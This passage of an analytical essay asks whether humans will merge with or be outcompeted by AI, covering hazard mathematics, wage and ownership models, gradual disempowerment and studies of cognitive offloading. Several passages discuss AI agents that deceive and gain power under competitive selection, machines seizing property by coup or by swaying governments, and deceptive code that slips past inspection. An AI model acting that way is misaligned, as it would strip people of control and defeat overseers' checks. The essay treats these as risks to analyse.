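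Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how fast the hazard, or the risk per unit of time that a condition ends, must fall for that condition to have a chance of lasting forever. They study existential catastrophe, but the same mathematics applies to leaving the human condition. The chance of lasting forever is e^(−*R*), where *R* is the hazard added up over all future time. The human condition may therefore last forever if *R* is finite, but must end if *R* is infinite.

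Even if the chance of leaving the present condition falls every century, leaving can still be inevitable, because the chances can add up to infinity. Suppose the chance is 10% in the first century, 10%/2 in the second, 10%/3 in the third and so on. The present condition must then end eventually, but it has a 59% chance of lasting 10,000 years. It also has about a 19% chance of lasting a billion years, though the Sun may well end it before then.

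| Chance of leaving the present condition | Still in it after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 0.02% every year | 82% | 14% | 0 |
| 10% in the first century, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 74% | 59% | 0 |
| 10% in the first century, halving every century | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The second row is a crude historical estimate that counts agriculture and the Industrial Revolution as two departures from an earlier human condition in roughly 10,000 years, or one every 5,000 years. Two events are far too few to establish a rate, and the current pace of change suggests that the true rate is higher.

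One reason to expect the hazard to fall is Lindy's law, the observation that things which do not wear out, such as technologies, tend to last longer the older they already are. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives the law's mathematical form from the assumption that expected remaining life is proportional to age. If something's expected remaining life equals its present age, its chance of reaching *k* times that age is 1/*k*². The hazard is inversely proportional to age, so it falls too slowly for anything to last forever.

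Applied to the human condition, the law's estimate depends heavily on when that condition began. If it began with industry around 1760, it has about a 4% chance of lasting another thousand years. If it began with agriculture, the chance is about 83%. By Bostrom's definition no human society has ever been posthuman, so one could also date it from the origin of the species some 200,000 years ago, which makes the chance 99%. Because the estimate is based only on age, it would be just as high on the day before someone cured ageing, so it is not a good reason to ignore evidence about particular technologies.

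Political control could also lower the hazard. Bostrom grants that a plateau could last longer than recurrent collapse, because a very stable regime with much better surveillance might choose to preserve its status quo. But people living under total surveillance might reasonably say that their condition had already changed.

Without something like that, it is hard to lower the hazard from catastrophe and the hazard from transformation at the same time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that catastrophe could become less likely as societies grow richer, because people with more to lose and more to spend will pay more for safety. In their model, this can happen even if each new technology is dangerous. But the same growth would probably also bring longer lives, better drugs and more capable machines, which would make transformation more likely.

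The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* argues that halting technology is not perfectly safe if any risky technology already exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if history repeated itself often enough, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

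This dilemma is a better argument for instability than the formula alone, because it gives a reason why the total hazard might stay well above zero. It does not prove that the hazard will stay there, since a society could in principle learn to manage its dangerous technologies without adopting the ones that would transform it.

### From instability to merger

Even if the present human condition is certain to end, humans need not merge with AI, because Bostrom's definition of posthumanity does not require human nature to change. A trillion ordinary people living in space colonies would meet the definition. So would a population in which medicine had made depression and anxiety rare, or one in which people used very good, removable headsets to control nearly everything they saw and heard.

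Merging with AI is one way to cross the threshold for mental ability, but genetic or pharmaceutical enhancement might also do it. Uploading would be an unusually effective route to posthumanity, though not the only one, because it could cross several thresholds at once. Uploads could copy themselves and would not age.

Machines could also transform the world without merging with people. Haqq-Misra and colleagues called one group of their technological futures "living parallel to machines". In these futures, partly or wholly autonomous systems manage a technological world that shares no elements with the living one. In another group, "technology flees Earth". Both groups passed the researchers' test for consistency.

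Bostrom goes further in the shorter essay than in the longer one, writing that if humanity avoids existential catastrophe, it would be "myopic" to assume that technology will not eventually transform human nature. This prediction is closer to a merger with AI, but gene editing could also change human nature, and people would still think entirely with biological brains.

If the present human condition could end in several ways, each with a constant yearly chance, the probability that a particular one happens first is its yearly chance divided by the total. Leslie's 30% risk of extinction over five centuries works out at about 0.07% a year. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction has that chance, posthumanity without a merger has 0.02%, and a merger has 0.01%. The total is 0.1% a year, so the present condition is almost certain to end within 10,000 years, but the chance that a merger ends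 it is only one in ten. Anyone who argues that a merger is likely has to show that its share of the total is large, and nothing in Bostrom's case against a plateau shows this.

The argument that the present condition will end eventually does not show that it will end this century. With the same total hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of leaving it is about 2% by 2045, Kurzweil's date, and about 7% by 2100. Even odds by 2100 would require a hazard of about 0.9% a year, nine times as high. The hazard may well be that high, or much higher, if the forecasts of superhuman AI within a few years are right. But the case would then rest on those forecasts, together with some reason to think that people could not keep their place beside such machines, and the long-run argument would add very little.

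## Would unchanged people be outcompeted by machines?

The usual reason for thinking that people could not keep their place beside advanced machines is economic and military competition. The argument has four steps:

1. Machines come to do most valuable work better than people, or more cheaply.
2. Anyone with a spare computer can copy them, so the supply of such work grows until its price falls to roughly the cost of running a machine.
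3. Companies, governments and armies that rely on machines outgrow or defeat those that keep people in charge, and the rest imitate them or shrink.
4. People therefore lose their income, their influence, or both.

This result could come about even if nobody wanted it and the machines weren't hostile. The forecast of superhuman AI by Lifland and colleagues covers only the first step. The other three steps are claims about economics and politics, which could be wrong even if the forecast is right.

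Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted". Rivals may take all the resources, so that the losers die out, or the losers may survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps falling. He was discussing future digital minds, but the distinction applies equally well to people with ordinary brains.

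### Minds that can be copied

In Bostrom's view, the small families that keep humans out of evolutionary equilibrium also help explain modern prosperity. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, as it has for two centuries. Slow human reproduction has also helped, since a couple can have about one child a year and the child takes about fifteen years to mature. An upload or an AI could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would be ready to work at once. Bostrom suggests that such a population might double in days or less.

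If a single uploaded mind doubled every week, there would be about 4.5 quadrillion copies (2^52) after a year, or more than half a million for every person now alive. Resources could not grow that fast. Even if a civilisation expanded in every direction at the speed of light, the volume within its reach would grow only with the cube of time, increasing by about a third between its tenth and eleventh years. Exponential growth eventually overtakes polynomial growth, so the average mind would become poorer until it could no longer afford to copy itself often. Bostrom concludes that a government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let uploads copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt.

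In practice, each copy needs a computer to run on, and companies cannot build chip factories and power stations in a week, so the supply of hardware would limit how fast the copies could multiply. Bostrom's argument also assumes that the copies have some claim to an income. If they are someone's property, the owner decides how many to run, and nobody has to support them. But the effect on human wages would be much the same either way.

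The economist Robin Hanson worked out that effect for uploads in a 1994 essay and later in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). Suppose an uploaded accountant does work worth $50 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Each copy at first earns its employer $49 an hour, so employers keep adding copies until the price of accountancy falls close to $1 an hour. A human accountant cannot live on that. A company that had the only such upload could keep the price higher, but it would still have good reason to charge slightly less than human accountants do.

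Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gets a milder result for wages. He models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work if given enough computing power. In the long run, a person's wage cannot exceed the value that could be produced with the computing power needed to replace their work, because above that level an employer would do better to use the computing power instead. If machines do the same work, the wage settles at exactly that level. Restrepo finds that wages stay above zero and are on average higher than before AGI.

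But people's share of total income falls towards nothing, because compute keeps growing while the number of people does not. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs at most 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10^26 of all computation, and in his model labour's share of income could be no larger than that.

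Restrepo and Hanson disagree about wages largely because Restrepo's model contains no scarce resource that people and machines both need. In his model, people could always ignore the machines and keep working for one another, so the machines cannot make them poorer on average. In reality, both need land and energy. If the owners of data centres could outbid farmers and householders for these, people could not keep working for one another as before.

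### A growing fortune and a shrinking share

Suppose people own $100 of wealth and machine-run companies control another $100. The human pool grows at 3% a year and the machine-run pool at 30%. After 20 years, the human pool is worth $100 × 1.03^20, or about $181, and the machine-run pool is worth $100 × 1.30^20, or about $19,005. People are 81% richer, but their share of the total has fallen from 50% to 0.9%.

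The 81% is the important figure for survival as long as the price of necessities rises by less, but it could rise by more. Total wealth has grown 96-fold, and if the price of land grew in proportion, $181 would buy less than 2% of the land that $100 bought at the start. People could then have more money than before and still be unable to afford somewhere to live.

The 0.9% is the important figure for control because it measures how much people could achieve in anything settled by money, such as an auction, a shareholder vote or an arms race. But each voter in a democracy gets one vote, rich or poor, so people with 1% of the wealth could still govern, as long as the state kept obeying its voters.

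The example also leaves open who owns the machine-run pool, and the answer changes the result completely.

| Arrangement | Human wealth after 20 years | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| People own only the slow pool | $181 | 0.9% |
| People also own a tenth of the machine-run pool | $2,081 | 11% |
| People own both pools | $19,186 | 100% |
| People's own pool also earns 30%, but they spend 3 points of it each year; the machines reinvest everything | $11,914 | 39% |

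In the last row, people earn the same return on their investments as the machines do and fall behind only because they spend part of it. After a century, their share would be about 9%. Even wealthy owners would slowly lose ground to rivals that never consumed anything, though at that rate they would have generations to respond.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Competition also affects which machines people end up with. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection occurs wherever there is variation, a way to pass on traits, and differences in how well the variants spread, even outside biology. AI development meets these conditions because companies release many models, build new ones from the most successful, and drop those that customers ignore. He expected competition between companies and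 between militaries to produce AI agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power.

This depends on which traits people select for. Breeders have selected dogs for docility for thousands of years, and a company whose AI cheats its customers will lose them if they find out. Selection favours deception only where it helps a system spread and buyers either cannot detect it or do not care. Both conditions are plausible, especially when an AI deceives people other than its buyers, but neither is inevitable.

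Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the broadest form of the competitive argument in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of civilisation if machines became the more competitive choice in almost every role, including adviser, artist and companion. This could happen without a sudden takeover or any coordinated attempt by AI to gain power.

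Employers would replace workers with machines, and then the people who make business decisions, so human choices would guide less and less of what the economy produces. AI would also supply more of what people read and watch, and so influence which ideas spread. Until now, a culture that made people unproductive tended to fail because its society needed their work. Once machines do the work, a culture that harms people could survive. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need their labour and taxes, so a government that gets both from machines has less reason to respond.

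Kulveit and colleagues think that these losses would reinforce one another, since money influences politics and culture, and culture influences how people spend and vote. They conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people might stay numerous and prosperous while losing any meaningful influence, but the loss would be permanent only if they also lost every realistic means of regaining it. A human share of 0.9% would not make the loss permanent if voters could still pass a wealth tax and have officials collect it.

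### What if people own the machines?

Tom Davidson, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people would own the machine-run pool by default. This is his main economic objection to Kulveit and colleagues. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, copying may drive those wages down to subsistence, as Hanson predicted for uploads, and people would still earn more from capital than AIs earn from work. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

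People can live on their investments only if the AIs managing the money act in their interests and property rights last. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, notes that a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a company, and that it means something only while a state is willing and able to enforce it. Bostrom had warned that powerful machines could take property openly, in a coup, or subtly, by influencing governments to pass laws that favour them. Losing property is also more dangerous once wages disappear, because people can no longer work to replace what they lost.

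Owners can also lose control of what they legally own. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. Human shareholders of an AI-run economy could end up in a similar position. They might not lose control quietly, though, because people with that much to lose usually notice and resist. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II lost his throne in a revolution.

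Davidson makes a similar point about modern leaders. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems were honest and obedient, these leaders would learn that they were about to lose power and could agree to prevent it. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people. No calculation supports the figure, and leaders who can see a problem do not always solve it. Each might hand over more control to AI than they wanted to, because a rival who did so first would win. Still, his argument shows that the case that everyone will lose power is much weaker than the case that most people will.

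He concedes that only a small fraction of people would own significant capital. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also argues that AI which replaces labour would entrench those who already have power and weaken society's incentives to care about everyone else. For someone with no capital, it may make little difference whether machines or a few hundred billionaires run the world, and either outcome would end the status quo in which people in general direct their affairs.

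### Would people still have work?

David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage is economists' standard reply to the fear that a superior competitor will leave people with nothing to do. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals, while a person can write one report or cook 20 meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up one report for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a twentieth of a report. Both sides therefore gain if the machine writes, the person cooks, and they trade. The same principle explains why rich countries trade with poor ones.

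Comparative advantage stops protecting wages when a machine's owner can start another copy. As Kulveit points out, the owner can then have a machine cook without giving up any reports, and pays only to run a second machine. If future AI replaced human labour as efficiently as current AI replaces routine copywriting, he thinks the price of that labour could fall to one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, which is 0.15 cents an hour if the minimum wage is $15. Comparative advantage would still hold in theory, but explaining the task to a person would cost an employer more than 0.15 cents.

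Restrepo reaches a compatible conclusion from trade theory. When one of two trading countries is large enough, it produces both goods and its costs set their relative prices. An economy of AI systems would be the large country. Comparative advantage can therefore keep people in well-paid work only while machine capacity is scarce. Capacity may stay scarce for years if companies cannot build chips and power plants fast enough to meet demand, but that is no reason to expect human wages to hold up indefinitely.

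People might also find work that machines could do but that nobody needs to automate. Restrepo calls work "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and suggests hospitality, crafts, literature, design and even judging as examples. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are more likely to be "bottleneck" work, which machines would eventually take on because growth depends on it. People could keep doing all of some kinds of supplementary work, but the cost of the compute needed to replace them would limit their pay. If hotel staff earned more than that, for example, hotels would replace them.

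The best candidates for lasting human work are therefore jobs in which the customer wants a human. Restrepo doubts that there are many. He asks whether patients would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI that matched the best therapists, knew them perfectly and never got tired. Some might. People still pay to watch human chess players, decades after a computer first beat the world champion, because they want to watch people compete. If buyers kept spending a steady share of their growing incomes on human work of this kind, wages could grow with the economy, contrary to Restrepo's model. This would be a good answer to the fear of poverty, but workers would still depend on whoever had the money to hire them.

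### Laws, taxes and rival countries

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes one possible legal protection, the "A-corp", a corporation that AI systems would run and humans would own. An AI that tried to spend the company's money on its own goals would have to overcome opposition from an owner who didn't want to pay for them. The paper acknowledges that AI will become more important to the economy regardless of the law, and it leaves some kinds of disempowerment for politics to address.

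*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing AI by the token, the small unit of text that a language model processes, and doing so before governments lose the incentive. It compares a government funded by AI to one funded by oil, which has little need of its citizens. The comparison is useful but overstated, because the paper includes Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most people live in abject poverty, and both are fairly rich. Norway is a better guide, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and put much of the revenue into a public fund. Its example supports the advice to legislate early, because institutions that people build while they still have leverage may survive after they lose it.

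Bostrom also considers taxing efficient but worthless activity to subsidise lives that people value. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals. Countries would then compete with each other, and those that protected their people would gradually lose influence. They might even cut their protections before that happened, once they saw that they were falling behind.

### When does competition decide the future?

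Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming, which fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming, and over thousands of years farmers came to occupy nearly all the good land. Yet early farmers were less well nourished than foragers and had more disease. Merging with AI resembles taking up farming, which let foragers survive but only by giving up their way of life.

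Modern societies seem to have more choice. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although Assadi thinks this puts them at a competitive disadvantage. He suggests two reasons why this freedom might not last. Wealth lets people do things that are not competitive, but wealth per person may eventually stop growing. Technology has also been changing too fast for any one set of institutions to prove itself the most competitive and drive out the others, but this could happen if technology stabilized.

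Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent competition from deciding the future:

- **A world government**, which could forbid practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Bostrom's more general term is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level.
- **Strong coordination without a world government.** In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one spot a day. Governments managed something similar on a global scale when they limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
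- **A strong advantage for defenders**, which would let a community ignore its competitors. Some of the Andaman Islanders still live by hunting and gathering, because for most of history farmers had no ships that could reach them.

Advanced AI could make each of these more or less likely. It might monitor treaties and negotiate better ones, or it might make cheating easier. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked honest but would certify fakes. The winning program let an object with very little fissile material pass as a weapon. AI systems that checked one another's code might also struggle to detect this kind of deception.

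If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least the chance that they all fail. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have failed, must put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. To get below 1%, they would need to give each condition a chance of almost 80%. Assadi gives no figures of his own, and the calculation leaves out futures in which humanity dies out or uncontrolled AI seizes power first. The argument is a good one against complacency, but it does not show that unchanged people will probably lose. An evolutionary future might also turn out well, since Assadi defines it by how it comes about and not by how good it is.

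### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The paper argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, political conflict and refusal to adopt a technology. Jedlička compares the situation to a bank run, in which depositors who expect a healthy bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take over could transform politics long before AI is able to take over.

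This is a fair criticism of any forecast of a smooth decline. But resistance can fail, as it did when foragers resisted farmers. To succeed, it would probably need to produce one of Assadi's three conditions, and Jedlička's own point that countries will adopt AI at different speeds suggests that would be hard. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* is less hopeful, and questions whether present institutions are healthy enough to notice and correct the problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with Kulveit and colleagues about the danger but knows of no good solution.

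Davidson is less worried, because people would have time to study a slow problem and powerful AI to help them fix it. This is convincing for the early stages, but less so as people's share of wealth and force declines, since by the time the harm is obvious they may have less power to reverse it.

More evidence could narrow these disagreements. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a technology podcast. Optimists and pessimists about jobs differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. For instance, Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagreed about whether the gains would go to a few people and whether the labour market would recover without government help. They also disagreed about values, which data cannot settle, including how much disruption a beneficial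 change could justify.

This competition will probably start in a mild form. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete with others who use AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. If AI-assisted people are faster or cheaper, they could take over important work even when what they produce reflects human values less well than unaided people's work would. An office worker whose colleagues all use AI may then have to use it too, and would rely on a machine for part of their thinking because of their colleagues' choices.

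## Has the merger already begun through phones and chatbots?

Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge "has already started" and that people were "a few years in". By that account, it began more than a decade ago. He said that phones control people, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. He added that no single person understood the algorithms behind all this any more, and that he had become extremely addicted to the internet himself before making a real effort to resist. He also thought that people and AI were evolving together, because AI changes people and people then improve the AI.

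Almost all of this evidence shows technology influencing people from outside, which does not make a person and a machine one thinker. Replying to the essay, Hudson objected that if using technology or deferring to it counted, the merge would have "already started in crows", which also use tools. Hudson suggested looking for technical progress "with humans out of the loop", such as machines designing new materials. But that would show machines advancing without people, which is nearly the opposite of a merger.

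Altman's claim would be much stronger if a device outside the body could be part of its user's mind. There is a well-known philosophical argument that it can.

### Otto's notebook

In the video game Tetris, players rotate falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second, but rotating it on screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, so players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, ask what would change if a brain implant rotated the shape as fast as the button does. The implant's work would seem to be part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job from outside the skull, and the dispute is over whether that difference matters.

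Their general rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that a process people would call thinking if it happened inside the head is also part of a person's thinking when it happens outside the head.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street as well. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as memory does for her. On their view, if he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have believed that instead, with no difference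 inside his head.

They don't think that everything a person can look up is part of that person's mind. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a good candidate:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically trusts what he finds.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

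"The Extended Mind" (1998) treats the first three criteria as crucial and the fourth as debatable. It describes the internet as "likely to fail on multiple counts" except for someone unusually reliant on computers, good at using them, and trusting, but such people are no longer unusual.

### Does an AI assistant qualify?

Few people consult AI as consistently as Otto consults his notebook. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39.4% of US adults aged 18 to 64 said they used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. By late 2025, 21% of US workers did at least some work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier, and 31% of US adults said they interacted with AI several times a day. These figures have probably risen since. But interacting with AI could mean using a navigation app, and several times a day is far less often than anyone uses their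 own memory. A programmer who never writes code without an AI assistant might still meet the condition for programming, since Clark and Chalmers allow that someone can rely on an outside source in only one domain.

The access condition is easier to meet, because an assistant on a phone answers within seconds and Clark and Chalmers do not require a fast link. They imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain but who still counts as believing whatever she can retrieve without a struggle. If they are right about Lucy, high bandwidth matters less to a merger than many supporters of brain implants assume.

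A bigger problem is that the assistant may not find the right information. For *ChatGPT, extended* (2025), Smart, Clowes and Clark built a chatbot called Digital Andy that could search 58 of Clark's publications. It could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when they divided the texts into paragraphs, but failed to find that he had a cat when they divided the same texts into longer sections. An assistant that searches stored notes about its user could have similar gaps.

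The condition of automatic trust implies that the less critically someone uses a chatbot, the stronger the case for counting it as part of their mind. Otto does not check his notebook against other sources, but chatbots make enough mistakes that a sensible user does check them. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a chatbot used well is "consulted, not extended". Many people are less careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice has this effect even when it is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

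An AI assistant fails the fourth condition most clearly. Everything in Otto's notebook is there because he once accepted it, whereas people usually ask a chatbot about questions they have not yet settled. The exceptions are facts and preferences that a user has told the assistant to remember.

By these standards, the best candidates on a phone are its calendar and contacts list, which the owner fills in, checks constantly and seldom doubts. The feeds that Altman found so powerful are among the worst, because someone else controls what they contain and much of it appears without the user asking for it. Smart and colleagues noticed a related problem with Digital Andy, which they decided was not an extended system. A separate app triggered every search of its stored texts, whereas Otto decides for himself when to open his notebook.

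Clark is more optimistic about AI than this might suggest. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued in 2025 that generative AI can in principle be part of an extended mind, and that people therefore need "extended cognitive hygiene". They should be as careful about which thinking they hand over to AI as about what they let into their own heads. This advice is sensible, but it is in tension with automatic trust. A user can reconcile the two by testing an assistant thoroughly on one kind of task and then relying on it for that task without checking every answer, much as people learn when to trust their own memory.

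Margondai and colleagues prefer to drop the requirement of trust and call such systems "AI extenders", a term from Hernández-Orallo and Vold. Dropping the requirement makes it easier to include chatbots, but harder to explain why a textbook or a good accountant should not count too.

### Coupled to a mind, or part of it?

The best-known objection to the extended mind is that a tool can be coupled to a mind without being part of it. For example, a singer adjusts to her pianist throughout a song, but his fingers are not part of her voice. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* traces the dispute to early critics of the thesis, including Adams and Aizawa in 2001. Proponents of embedded cognition think the environment only supports the mind. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that they disagree with Clark and Chalmers about whether any of that support is literally part of the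 mind.

Defenders reply that they are not relying on coupling alone. According to *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, they hold that Otto and Inga have beliefs with the same content, Otto's stored on paper and Inga's in biological memory. Zhao challenges critics either to reject functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right role, or to name something testable that a fully integrated AI system would still lack. Zhao also accepts that the theory would fail if long-term studies did not find people and their AI systems converging as it predicts.

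Other defenders have given up the comparison with the brain. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a "second wave" of theorists who think that a tool can extend the mind by complementing the brain, as long as the thinking emerges from the interaction between them. This view suits chatbots better, since they are not much like memory, but it makes the boundary harder to draw, because a singer and a pianist also produce something together that neither could produce alone.

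The dispute matters less to Altman's claim than it seems to. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, Otto still does all the reasoning and makes all the decisions. His mind is larger, but he has not joined with another thinker. If a notebook were enough for a merger, people would have been merging with their tools since the invention of writing. Altman would then be right that the merge had started, but he would be describing the status quo, not a change about to replace it.

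A chatbot is a more serious candidate for merger than a notebook because it can do some of the reasoning. What happens when someone who has relied on it has to reason alone?

### What people can do without the tool

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for letting a tool remember or reason for you. The evidence on older tools is mixed. A famous 2011 study reported that people remember things less well when they expect to be able to look them up, but Margondai and colleagues note that parts of it have repeatedly failed to replicate. They also cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which declined faster over three years.

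*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiments on chatbots, three randomised trials with 1,222 Americans. One group worked on fraction problems or reading questions with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and the other worked without AI. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. People could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping was a sign of giving up.

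| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided, after AI | Solved unaided, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed weak participants from the control group, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on an unaided test at the start. The gap in scores shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

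How people used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups started with similar scores, but people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

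These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. Part of it probably came from a lack of practice rather than a loss of ability, since the control group had just solved similar problems alone. For a student, though, missing the practice may be just as harmful. In a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved results during maths practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%.

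*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. The study used ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths platform owned by McGraw Hill, which employs four of the five researchers. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but they have to work through ALEKS's interactive graph problems on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% among college students, 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. In separate placement tests, students also sped up on word problems when unsupervised, but not when supervised.

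On supervised tests, college students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 80% of students used to get a question right, about 75% would now. This estimate comes from only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The records also don't show which students used AI. Still, the odds of a correct answer on unsupervised tests rose by 85%, and it is hard to think of anything except outside help that would improve results on unsupervised tests while worsening them on supervised ones.

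Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of 19 specialists who performed colonoscopies. When working without AI, the specialists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. But the patients in the two periods differed, and the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly, so the study is weak evidence that the doctors had become less skilled.

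Some evidence also suggests that technology does not harm thinking in general. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though this may be because healthier people are more likely to use it. Reviews of classroom research also found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Chatbots could be different because they can take over composing an argument as well as doing arithmetic, but Margondai and colleagues consider this a hypothesis with only early support.

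In some cases, relying on AI makes it harder to stop. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who handed even more of the work to AI when they got stuck. One student let AI build the parts of a project that the student knew least about. The AI changed so much at once that the student could not tell whether it was on the right track, and the program never worked as intended.

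Better design can weaken this dependence. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people practised fractions and then took a test without AI. Between problems, some saw messages about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer and raised their odds of success on the unaided test by about 50%. Offering more points for working without help had no detectable effect on either.

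### Enhancement, augmentation and dependence

Erler and Müller count a technology as enhancing a person only if it changes how that person functions, by improving an ability beyond the normal range or adding a new one. Their broader term, "intellectual augmentation", also includes tools that improve a person's decisions or results without changing the person. A good way to tell the difference is to take the tool away. The people in Liu and colleagues' experiments did better while they had AI and worse once they lost it, so the AI augmented their results without enhancing the people themselves. An AI tutor that left students better at fractions on their own would at least have changed the students. Maier and colleagues cite research in which AI-written maths hints produced learning gains comparable to those from human tutors.

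Augmentation is often good enough. Erler and Müller imagine Theodore, who lets an AI adviser invest his savings because he doesn't want to learn how to do it himself. But they think that someone who always followed an AI's advice on serious moral choices, and could only repeat its reasons, would have failed to develop an important part of themselves. One reply is that the adviser is part of that person's mind, so its reasoning is their own, but Erler and Müller point out that this depends entirely on the disputed extended mind thesis.

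Clark and Chalmers say that removing the external part of an extended mind reduces a person's abilities, just as removing part of the brain would. They would also expect performance to drop if the person lost a tool that was not part of the mind, so a drop cannot settle whether the tool was. The offloading studies therefore measure dependence. Asking who controls a system is a more useful way to tell whether a dependent person has merged with it.

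Most people who use a chatbot depend on a company. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* makes this point about phones, arguing that people have handed part of their memory and navigation to devices that firms with their own interests own, monitor and sometimes manipulate. Clark and Chalmers asked, without answering, whether Otto would believe information that someone else had slipped into his notebook. Such tampering would be unusual for Otto, but an AI company can change how an assistant answers millions of people with a single update.

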